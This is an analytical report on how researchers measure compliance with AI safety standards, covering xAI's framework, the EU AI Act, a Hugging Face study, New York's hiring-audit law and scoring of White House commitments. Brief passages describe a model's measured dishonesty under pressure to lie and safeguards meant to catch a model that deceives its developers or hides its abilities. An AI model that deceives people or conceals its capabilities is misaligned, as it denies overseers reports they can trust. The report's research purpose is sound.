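# Measuring Adoption of AI Safety Standards, and What Automated Compliance Checks Can Show

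## Safety standards for AI and what counts as following one

AI safety standards are written requirements for how developers build, test, release and label AI systems. Legislatures have passed some as law, standards bodies have issued others for voluntary use, and some companies have written their own. Most date from 2023 or later. Researchers now try to measure how many developers follow them. The results depend on what counts as following, since a company can sign a standard, publish the document it calls for and still do only part of what the document says.

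xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is a case in point. In May 2024 it was one of sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains two promises that matter here. Each company would publish, by the next summit in France, a framework for managing severe risks, with thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. And no company would deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

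xAI published a draft framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, and xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. The company missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the findings of The Midas Project, a watchdog group. In July it released Grok 4 without publicly disclosed safety testing, according to Fortune (2025). The final framework is dated 20 August 2025. In it xAI (2025) stated that it would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a test that puts questions to a model neutrally and then under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model shows a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicts it.

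Six days later, xAI published the model card (a developer's summary of a model and its test results) for a new coding model. *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI wrote that this raised no serious concern because the model was for coding and the company did not expect wide use of it as a general assistant. But the card also says that xAI ran the test because people can use the model for general chat. xAI added in its launch post that the model had already been out for a week under the codename "sonic". In the week that California's governor signed a law on such frameworks, The Information reported that xAI had violated its own policy.

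It is hard to say whether xAI complies. It signed the Seoul text and published a framework, about six months late if only the final version counts. The framework sets a numerical limit on MASK, as the Seoul text asks, but the company released a model that was over the limit. The framework also says xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The model card gives no result for that test, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model passed. The breach on MASK may not have mattered much. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning the danger of a powerful model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. If that is right, a model under the limit would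 have been hardly any safer.

### Five levels of adoption

Those answers differ because each concerns a different degree of following. It helps to separate five:

1. endorsing a standard;
2. publishing the document it requires;
3. meeting its stated requirements;
4. carrying them out in daily practice;
5. reducing harm as a result.

Endorsement, meaning a signature or a public statement of support, is the easiest thing to observe. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, a set of measures for marking and labelling what AI systems produce, has a public list of signatories. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 of them on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, the National Bank of Romania and the provincial council of Barcelona. A signature establishes little about conduct, however. According to the European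 Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), signatories "signal their intent to adhere".

Publishing the required document takes more work and is nearly as easy to see. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen at Seoul, so six companies that had promised a framework were not on the list. If a standard calls for publication, an outsider can see whether the document exists and usually when it appeared, but some standards don't call for it. Companies that sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models send their framework to the European AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, and must publish a summary only where one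 is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. A search of company websites would miss a framework filed only with the AI Office.

A developer meets the stated requirements when the document, file or model has the properties they specify. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger new safeguards) and that eight include conditions for halting development. The Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds by estimates of risk or by other factors, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily breach them. Once a company has written a framework to satisfy the Seoul commitments, that framework becomes a standard with its own requirements. xAI satisfied the Seoul commitments on this point by setting a limit, but broke its own framework by exceeding it. Outsiders know about the breach only because xAI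 published the figure.

Daily practice is much harder to observe. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by The Midas Project that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model in that category, apparently without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. By July, some experts cited by Fortune (2026) also questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models. Outsiders cannot settle these disputes from public documents, because the evidence is in logs, access settings and employees' memories. It comes out through incidents, whistleblowers, auditors or the company's own reports. Even full access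 to the logs would not settle what the framework's ambiguous wording required.

Finding out whether a standard reduces harm requires evidence from outside the company. The EU's labelling rules are meant to reduce fraud, impersonation and deception. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that a label tells people how content was made but not whether it is true. The people most responsible for fraud are also the least likely to label their content. In Sweden, fraudsters used AI-made pictures of a well-known fund manager to cheat an investor out of 600,000 kronor. Those pictures would have gone unlabelled even if every honest publisher had followed the rules. To show that a rule reduced harm, a researcher would need figures on harm before and after it took effect, and a way to estimate what would have happened without it.

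A developer need not reach the levels in order. It can mark every file its system produces without having signed the code. It can also run careful risk assessments and publish nothing, and a survey of published documents will then rank it below a company whose staff ignore its polished framework.

### Standards, commitments, laws and certificates

A *standard* is a written set of requirements for a product, process or organisation. It may be voluntary or legally binding. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise to do certain things, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The Seoul commitments are an example. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

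An artefact or process *conforms* to a standard when it meets the standard's stated requirements, whereas a developer *complies* when it does what an applicable law or commitment requires. A company may conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, in a country where no law mentions it. A company can also comply without conforming. Meta declined to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, but the law behind the code still binds it, and it can comply by showing through other adequate means that it fulfils its duties, as METR explains in a guide to the new AI laws. Scoring Meta against the code would measure its conformance to a document it never accepted.

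*Certification* is written confirmation by an outside body that something it has examined conforms to a standard. A certificate covers only what the body examined. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, but does not certify any particular model.

A voluntary standard can also become binding without any change to its text. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes several ways this happens in the United States. Texas gives developers a defence in court if they follow a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. California requires developers to disclose whether and how they use national and international standards. Judges have long admitted industry standards as evidence of what counts as reasonable care, even where no statute refers to them. California's SB 53 goes furthest in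 making companies' own promises binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A voluntary commitment from 2025 may therefore be an enforceable duty in 2026, which gives companies a reason to make fewer precise commitments.

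### Requirements on artefacts, processes and outcomes

How much an outsider can verify depends heavily on what the requirement covers. An artefact requirement concerns an object that someone can inspect, such as a file, a web page or a model. For example, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. According to the Swedish news report *2 december* (Dagens PS, 2026), the accompanying code recommends at least two layers of marking for most material other than text, including digitally signed and time-stamped information inside the file. A program that has the file can look for these marks.

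A process requirement concerns what people do. For example, the EU's code for general-purpose models recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before its release. An inspector can't tell from the finished model whether they did, and needs records and interviews, or an auditor with access to both. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire such an auditor every year for a *procedural audit*, which is an outside review of whether a developer followed required processes rather than whether its models are safe. METR reads the statute this way because the statute doesn't direct the auditor to assess a model's safety.

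An outcome requirement would limit harm itself, for example to fewer than a given number of injuries a year. Such requirements are rare in this field. SB 53 uses thresholds of more than fifty deaths or injuries and more than $1 billion in damage to define which risks a developer must assess, but it sets no permitted level of harm. A new EU prohibition comes closer. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026 a provider may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent this. The legal test therefore still depends partly on the safeguards. xAI's limit on dishonesty applies to a model's score on a fixed set of questions. That score is a property of an artefact and a proxy for harm that nobody has measured, so the limit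 is not an outcome requirement.

Some rules depend on both the published text and how it was produced. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a publisher must disclose that AI generated a text on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An unlabelled article can therefore be legal while an identical one is not, if only the first meets both conditions.

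The *adoption rate* is the share of developers, models or repositories covered by a standard that follow it. To calculate it, researchers break vague requirements into *indicators*, each a single decidable question. For example, they might replace "Does the company take honesty seriously?" with "Is the dishonesty rate on MASK below 50 per cent?" An *automated check* is a program that returns a verdict on compliance from files, outputs, documents or answers, with no human judging the case. A *false pass* accepts a case that does not comply, as when a program checks only whether xAI's website has a framework. A *false fail* rejects a case that does comply, such as an unlabelled article that an editor had properly reviewed. *Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what people use it to judge, so the same measurement can be good for judging compliance and bad for judging safety,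 or the reverse. A program that compared xAI's dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent with its limit of 50 would have correctly judged the company's compliance with that limit, but AI Lab Watch argues that the limit itself is a poor measure of safety.

### The main instruments and their dates

The EU's AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for a model that can perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many systems. Article 53 places documentation duties on every provider of such a model. Providers of the most powerful models have heavier duties on safety and security. These are generally models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps by which developers measure computing effort), though the AI Office can exempt a model above that line or include one below it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital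 Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are located. The main instruments stand as follows in December 2026.

| Instrument | Covers | Requires | Binding? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 7 companies at first, 16 in the end | Testing before release, protection of model weights, marking of AI content, public reporting | No | July 2023 |
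| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first, 4 more later | Published framework with risk thresholds; no deployment if risks stay above them | No | May 2024; frameworks due February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Yes | In application since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; models from before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
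| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative systems; organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI texts | Machine-readable marks; visible labels | Yes | 2 August 2026; marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content | Signatories | Detailed measures for marking and labelling | No, but an accepted way to show compliance with Article 50 | Open for signature since June 2026 |
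| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, report with each model, incident reports, quarterly summaries on internal use, whistleblower protection | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports | Yes, once in effect | 1 January 2027 |
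| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster incident reports and a yearly procedural audit | Yes, once in effect | 1 January 2027; framework and audit, 1 January 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | A management system for AI, including risk assessment | No, unless a law or contract refers to it | December 2023 |

Only one of the three American state laws, California's, is in effect. In July 2026, legislators also postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices or recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. One reason they gave in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was that the technical standards providers needed to comply were late. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have longer to comply with Article 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's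 *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

Compliance deadlines affect what a measurement shows. The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new generative systems, but Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are in that older group, according to Dagens PS, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. An unmarked image that ChatGPT produced on 1 December would not be a violation of the marking duty, but one produced a day later could be.

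## The adoption rate: who is counted and what silence means

The adoption rate is a fraction, with the cases a standard covers in the denominator and those that follow it in the numerator. To calculate it, a researcher has to decide who falls under the standard, which of them to examine, what to accept as evidence, and how to score cases with no evidence. Any of these decisions can change the result by a large factor. For example, a researcher who scored ChatGPT's unmarked images from before 2 December as failures would be counting cases that don't belong in the fraction.

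### A search of Hugging Face

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) studied how people who share AI models respond to the EU AI Act. They collected the public text on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, rather than a sample of it. The platform hosts three kinds of repository: models, datasets, and Spaces, which are demonstrations and applications that run in a browser. Most repositories have a card, a page on which the owner describes the contents. Many also have discussions, where users raise questions, and nearly all have commits, which are records of changes with a short message from whoever made them. The researchers gathered about 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and more than 70 million commits from repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers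 of general-purpose models.

They searched this material for "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", the regulation's number (2024/1689) and the abbreviation "AIA". The search returned 2,000 cards, 73 discussions and 1,259 commits. Two coders independently read every item and gave each a single label. The coders agreed on the label for 95 per cent of the cards. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 for cards and 0.79 for discussions. The coders resolved their disagreements through discussion.

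The coders removed more than half of the matches. "AIA" alone produced about 1,400 false ones, mainly because "aia" is the international code for the Arosi language and because garbled characters on some cards matched it. After the coders removed these and text in languages other than English, 1,394 cards were left, or 0.033 per cent of the total. Only 41 discussions and 132 commits mentioned the Act.

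On 1,128 of the 1,394 cards, the owner makes a claim about how the repository relates to the Act, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners write that their model complies. Others tell users in the EU that they are responsible for complying with the Act, or note that their system may count as high-risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues observe that these statements mostly concern who is responsible for compliance and seldom how anyone achieves it, which makes the claims hard to check. Another 137 cards are for material about the Act, such as chatbots trained on its text, over a hundred are for tools that assess compliance, and three contain an allegation of a violation.

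The remaining nine argue that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One owner reasoned that the model was not general-purpose because its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, and attributed that threshold to the Act. The Act's definition contains no such number. The threshold comes from Commission guidelines, which are not legally binding. Even if the owner were right that the model was not general-purpose, this would have removed only the duties on general-purpose models, not those that depend on how someone uses the model.

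### Why 0.033 per cent is not a compliance rate

The adoption rate cannot be read as a rate of compliance with European law, because it counts many cards that the law's documentation duties do not cover. More than half of the 4.2 million Hugging Face cards describe datasets or Spaces, while the duties in Article 53 apply to providers of general-purpose models. A dataset on its own does not need such documentation, although a provider who trains a general-purpose model on it must include it in a public summary. Depending on what a Space does, its users may have to be told that they are dealing with an AI system.

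About two million cards do describe models, but many of those models are for a single task, and the study did not count how many are general-purpose. It also covered repositories created since 2016. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have a later deadline, so they could have done nothing by September 2026 and still have been within the law.

The Act also partly exempts open-source models, except the most powerful ones, which carry what the law calls systemic risk. Providers of exempt models need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must let others use and modify the model freely and must publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) and information about its architecture and use, so putting a model on Hugging Face is not enough. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers rely on the exemption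 without meeting its conditions. They cite a study by Stalnaker and colleagues in which only 37.8 per cent of models had a licence declared in a form that software can read. Without a licence tag, an outsider can't tell which duties apply, though the exemption may still be available.

The numerator is no better, because the search would miss a provider that published a complete training-data summary on the AI Office's template and a copyright policy but didn't write "AI Act" on the card. It would also find a provider that wrote "EU AI Act compliant" and did nothing else, and a chatbot trained on the text of the law, whose owner may have made no claim to follow it.

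The researchers acknowledge that a mention doesn't demonstrate compliance and that its absence doesn't imply a breach. They still conclude that compliance documentation on Hugging Face is insufficient and call for immediate action. In particular, they want the platform to run an automated check that would determine whether a repository needs compliance reporting, look for it, and notify the owner of the result. Their conclusion may be right, but the count is weak evidence for it because it doesn't separate publishers who owe documentation from those who don't. A platform check would have to make that separation first, which would be harder to program than the search because it depends on what a model can do, when it reached the European market and on what terms others may use it.

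### Different samples, different rates

Studies of what cards contain come closer to the law's requirements. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise two. Kapitsaki analysed the cards of 11,682 popular datasets against requirements related to Article 10, on data governance. Only 3.47 per cent described where the data came from, and 6.81 per cent had a section on bias and limitations. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the Act's Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation a high-risk system needs. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability.

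We can learn more about documentation from these numbers than from a count of mentions, but they aren't compliance rates either. Article 10 and Annex IV belong to the postponed rules for high-risk systems, and most uploads to Hugging Face are not high-risk systems. Kapitsaki's result is better read as a forecast that a company building a high-risk system on a popular public dataset will usually have to find out for itself where the data came from.

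The measured rate also depends on how popular the sampled datasets are. In a study of 7,433 dataset cards, Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but on only 7.9 per cent of the cards of datasets that nobody had downloaded. A sample from the top of the list would therefore give a rate about eleven times that of a sample from the bottom. The popular datasets are the right sample for learning what most users encounter, but not for learning what most publishers do. Researchers face a similar choice about whether to weight developers by the risk they pose. The result also depends on whether they count repositories or owners. A company that put a standard paragraph about the AI Act in a thousand repositories would supply a thousand mentions, and the Hugging Face study did not systematically check for repeated text from the same owner.

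*Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result depends on which projects researchers count. The study examined whether open-source projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, use AI models for consequential decisions in ways that the models' makers forbid. The standard was the makers' terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The researchers chose sixteen keywords meant to match the AI Act's high-risk areas and found 12,523 projects with matching labels. They kept only the 173 that depend on a widely used Hugging Face software library, excluding projects built with other tools. They then read the code and identified 45 projects in which a model's output drives decisions. Of those, 25 potentially breached the terms of at least one model.

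The paper reports this as 56 per cent of the 45 projects that passed all the filters. The figure would be 14 per cent of the 173 projects, or 0.2 per cent of the original 12,523. These two lower figures assume that no project outside the 45 breaks any terms, which nobody checked. The 56 per cent is the most defensible of the three because the researchers examined all 45 projects, but it applies only to those projects.

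Arshid and colleagues are less convincing on the AI Act. They place all 45 projects in high-risk areas because of the keywords used to find them, which include "blockchain", "drones" and "agriculture". None of these is among the uses that the paper quotes from the Act's list, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. They judge scope by labels that project owners chose to help other programmers find the projects, whereas a lawyer would ask what the software does and to whom.

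### When employers decide whether the law applies

The researchers decided who was covered in the GitHub study, but New York City's Local Law 144 leaves much of that decision to the employers it regulates. The law concerns discrimination rather than the severe risks that most AI safety standards address, but researchers have studied compliance with it unusually closely. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to select or promote staff must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

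The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore run identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own hiring process, which outsiders cannot see.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. After the researchers checked the findings and removed misidentified documents, 18 audit reports (5 per cent of the sample) and 13 notices (3 per cent) remained. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

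Even the 5 per cent may be too high for employers in general. Most of the sample came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, but the researchers added employers from a pilot study, which had looked for published audits and found 14 employers with them. They then drew 391 names at random from a list of 511. If all 14 were on that list, about 11 would be expected in the sample, and they could account for more than half of the 18 audits.

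Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. They introduced the term *null compliance* for cases where an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but cannot call this a violation, because the investigator doesn't know whether the rule applies. They list seven circumstances that would look the same from outside but have different legal consequences, shown in the last column.

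| What the employer has done | Is there a breach? |
|---|---|
| Uses no such tool | No |
| Uses a tool and has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| Uses a tool and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if the employer is wrong |
| Accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| Has had an audit and keeps the results private | Yes, if the tool is covered |
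| Has had an audit and sends the notice to candidates by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
| Has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the law requires a clear and conspicuous summary |

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits. The remaining employer had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply, but still used them elsewhere. Similarly, the owners of two older image generators on Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, retired them partly in anticipation of the AI Act. In both cases a rule changed what someone did, but neither would raise an adoption rate, because tools no longer in use are not counted.

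Researchers can also err in the other direction. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. If the employer was right, the law did not require it to post the audit. A researcher should establish that this employer belongs in the denominator before adding it to the numerator.

The published audits suggest that silent employers differ from those that publish. An audit divides the rate at which a tool selects members of each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that line. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local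 Law 144 sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so an employer with a bad result gains little by posting it and gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under federal law. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they were.

Two years later the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city enforces the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality and methods of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies had posted the results. Two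 official reviewers can therefore reach very different totals from the same documents. The Comptroller's figure does not give a failure rate of 17 in 32, because the violations are only potential and one company may account for several.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published audits. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that advises on such audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.) The comparison therefore shows that publishing an audit is poor evidence of meeting the law's requirements, but it doesn't cover employers that published none.

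For those employers, the city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline by calling with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. In its response to the audit, the department maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence when most of the auditors' test complaints never reached it. Applicants who never learn that software ranked them also have no reason to complain. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the law, too, often depends on employers to identify themselves as covered.

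Complaints can mislead in the opposite way when they are easy to make. Of the 41 discussions on Hugging Face that mention the AI Act, 15 report an alleged violation. One user opened ten of these 15, and other people reported that user as a spammer in three of the ten.

### The limits that missing evidence sets

How much can a researcher say when some of the evidence is missing? Suppose for the moment that everyone agrees on which cases a standard covers. Let *m* be the share of those cases for which the researcher cannot tell whether the developer complies, and let *r* be the share that comply among the rest. Let *q* be the share that comply among the unobserved cases. Nobody knows *q*. The true adoption rate *p* is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

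*p* = *r*(1 − *m*) + *qm*

Since *q* is a share, it must lie between 0 and 1. If no unobserved case complies, *q* is 0 and the second term vanishes. If all of them comply, *q* is 1 and the second term equals *m*. The true rate therefore lies between these limits:

*r*(1 − *m*) ≤ *p* ≤ *r*(1 − *m*) + *m*

The distance between the limits is *m*, whatever the value of *r*. If a researcher has no evidence on 60 per cent of the cases, the range is 60 percentage points wide. A study ten times as large with the same share of cases missing would have an equally wide range.

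Suppose a law covers 200 companies, and inspectors have established the facts for 50 of them and found that 40 comply. Then *r* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.75. The lower limit is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent, and the upper limit is 20 plus 75, or 95 per cent. Counting the silent companies as non-compliant gives a rate of 20 per cent. Leaving them out gives 80 per cent, which assumes that they comply as often as the others. Both figures are within the limits, and the data give no reason to choose either.

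The calculation also assumes that the inspectors judged the 50 observed companies correctly. If they missed as much as New York's department seems to have missed, *r* is too high, which makes both limits too high.

Local Law 144 is a harder case because the number of employers it covers is also unknown. Of the 391 employers in the sample, 18 had posted an audit, 23 said the law did not apply, and one had stopped using the tools in New York. Taking all of these at their word leaves 349 silent employers. If the law covers all 349, the denominator is 367, *m* is 349 divided by 367, or 95 per cent, and *r* is 1, because a search for posted audits can identify only employers that comply. The limits are then 5 per cent and 100 per cent. If the law covers only 30 of the 349, the denominator falls to 48 and the lower limit rises to 38 per cent, while the upper limit stays at 100. A headline of "5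 per cent compliance" would therefore describe the worst case, in which the law covers every silent employer and all of them break it.

The same reasoning applies to the search of Hugging Face. A search for mentions of the AI Act cannot identify a violation, even if it covers another four million cards. Its results are therefore compatible with anything from almost no compliance to full compliance by everyone the Act covers.

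Checking a random sample of the silent cases would narrow the range. In the example of the 200 companies, suppose inspectors choose 30 of the 150 silent ones at random, visit them and find that 12 comply. That puts *q* at about 40 per cent and the overall rate at about 50 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The 30 visits have cut the range for the overall rate from 75 points to about 24. The visits have to be compulsory. The 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports did so voluntarily, and an employer that has broken the law has good reason not to answer.

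Academic researchers have no power to compel anyone. The sources disagree on whether the city's department could look for violations without waiting for a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no such power, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it. The department has agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of published audits. It declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding potential violators in other ways.

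## Scoring the large developers on public evidence

Researchers who study the largest AI companies know in advance which ones to count when calculating an adoption rate, because the companies' signatures are public. There are few enough companies that researchers can also read most of what each has published, which nobody could do for the four million cards on Hugging Face. But they depend on what companies choose to publish and, in some projects, on answers to a questionnaire.

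### From a promise to a score

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on the safety and security of generative AI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies on the eight commitments. The third commitment, for example, was to protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

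The researchers split this promise into three yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might leak them, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. For each indicator, they wrote down what would count as a yes. General good practice in cloud security did not count, and neither did limits on access to data or code, because the promise concerns weights. They refined these criteria as they scored and disagreed, so they had seen some of the answers before they settled the criteria.

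Next they gathered each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies up to 31 December 2024. They also used Perplexity, a search service built on a language model, to look for company actions that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it returned. They left out journalism and leaks so that each company's score would depend only on what it chose to disclose.

Two of the researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and supported each with a source and a quotation. OpenAI passed on the secure environment and on access because it had described research environments built to protect weights and a service that controls who can reach them. The researchers found nothing from OpenAI on insider threats. Anthropic passed on insider threats because its framework mentions an insider risk programme, but failed on access because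 the framework describes access controls without specifying that they apply to weights. Meta failed on insider threats because it had announced only an intention to detect them. Nvidia sells insider threat detection to its customers but also failed, because it had not clearly disclosed that it uses such detection itself.

The two scorers agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but if both scorers gave passes at about the rate seen in the final scores, they would agree on half of the decisions by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.5. The coders who labelled Hugging Face cards reached a kappa of 0.91. Much of the disagreement between the two scorers came from the wording of the commitments.

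Many scoring projects also show companies their provisional scores and let them object. Companies can then point out documents that the researchers missed, though they can also argue for a better score. Wang and colleagues describe no such step, but they compare their findings with those of a journalist at MIT Technology Review, who in 2024 asked the seven original signatories how they had kept their promises and received answers from six. The two sets of findings largely agree.

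The last step is to combine the answers. OpenAI scored two out of three on the security of model weights, and its overall score is its total number of passes divided by thirty. Every indicator has the same weight, so the commitment on public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as the one on rewards for reporting flaws, which has two. Giving the eight commitments equal weight would lower the mean across all companies from 53 to 49 per cent and put Microsoft ahead of Google. Neither method is wrong, but the White House never ranked its commitments by importance, and counting indicators gives more weight to commitments that contain more phrases.

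### What the White House scores measure

On average, the companies passed 53 per cent of the thirty indicators. OpenAI passed 83.3 per cent and Apple 13.3 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the others. At most seven percentage points of this gap arose because the researchers accepted membership itself as evidence on two indicators about sharing information.

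Security of model weights had the lowest average score, 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero on it. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, but the search found no public document that adequately demonstrated the practice. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason not to describe their security to potential thieves. Actual adoption could therefore be anywhere from about 17 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Even the passing scores rely on companies' descriptions of themselves.

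The figure also depends on how the researchers treated Palantir, a data analytics company that, as far as they knew, did not develop frontier models. If Palantir scores zero on all three questions, the sixteen companies have 8 passes out of 48, or 17 per cent. But in the detailed scores, Palantir passes all three by default because the promise does not apply to it, which raises the average to 23 per cent. Eight companies whose models produce no sound or images also passed all four watermarking indicators by default. The overall mean of 53 per cent includes these 35 passes. Excluding them from both the numerator and the denominator would lower it to about 50 per cent.

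For the fourth commitment, Wang and colleagues asked for more than the companies had promised. The companies had agreed to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses in AI systems, *or* to include AI systems in existing bug bounty programmes, but the researchers scored the two actions as separate indicators. Adobe fulfilled the promise as written by extending its existing programme to its image generator, yet it scored only 50 per cent. Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta lost half of the marks for the same reason. If either action is enough, the average for this commitment rises from 34 to 50 per cent.

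It is also unclear which models the promises cover. The July text, which the first seven companies signed, applies to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any other model then released. The September version applies to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that the July wording arguably does not cover. For Meta they chose Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, so a promise to guard unreleased weights could apply to it only before its release.

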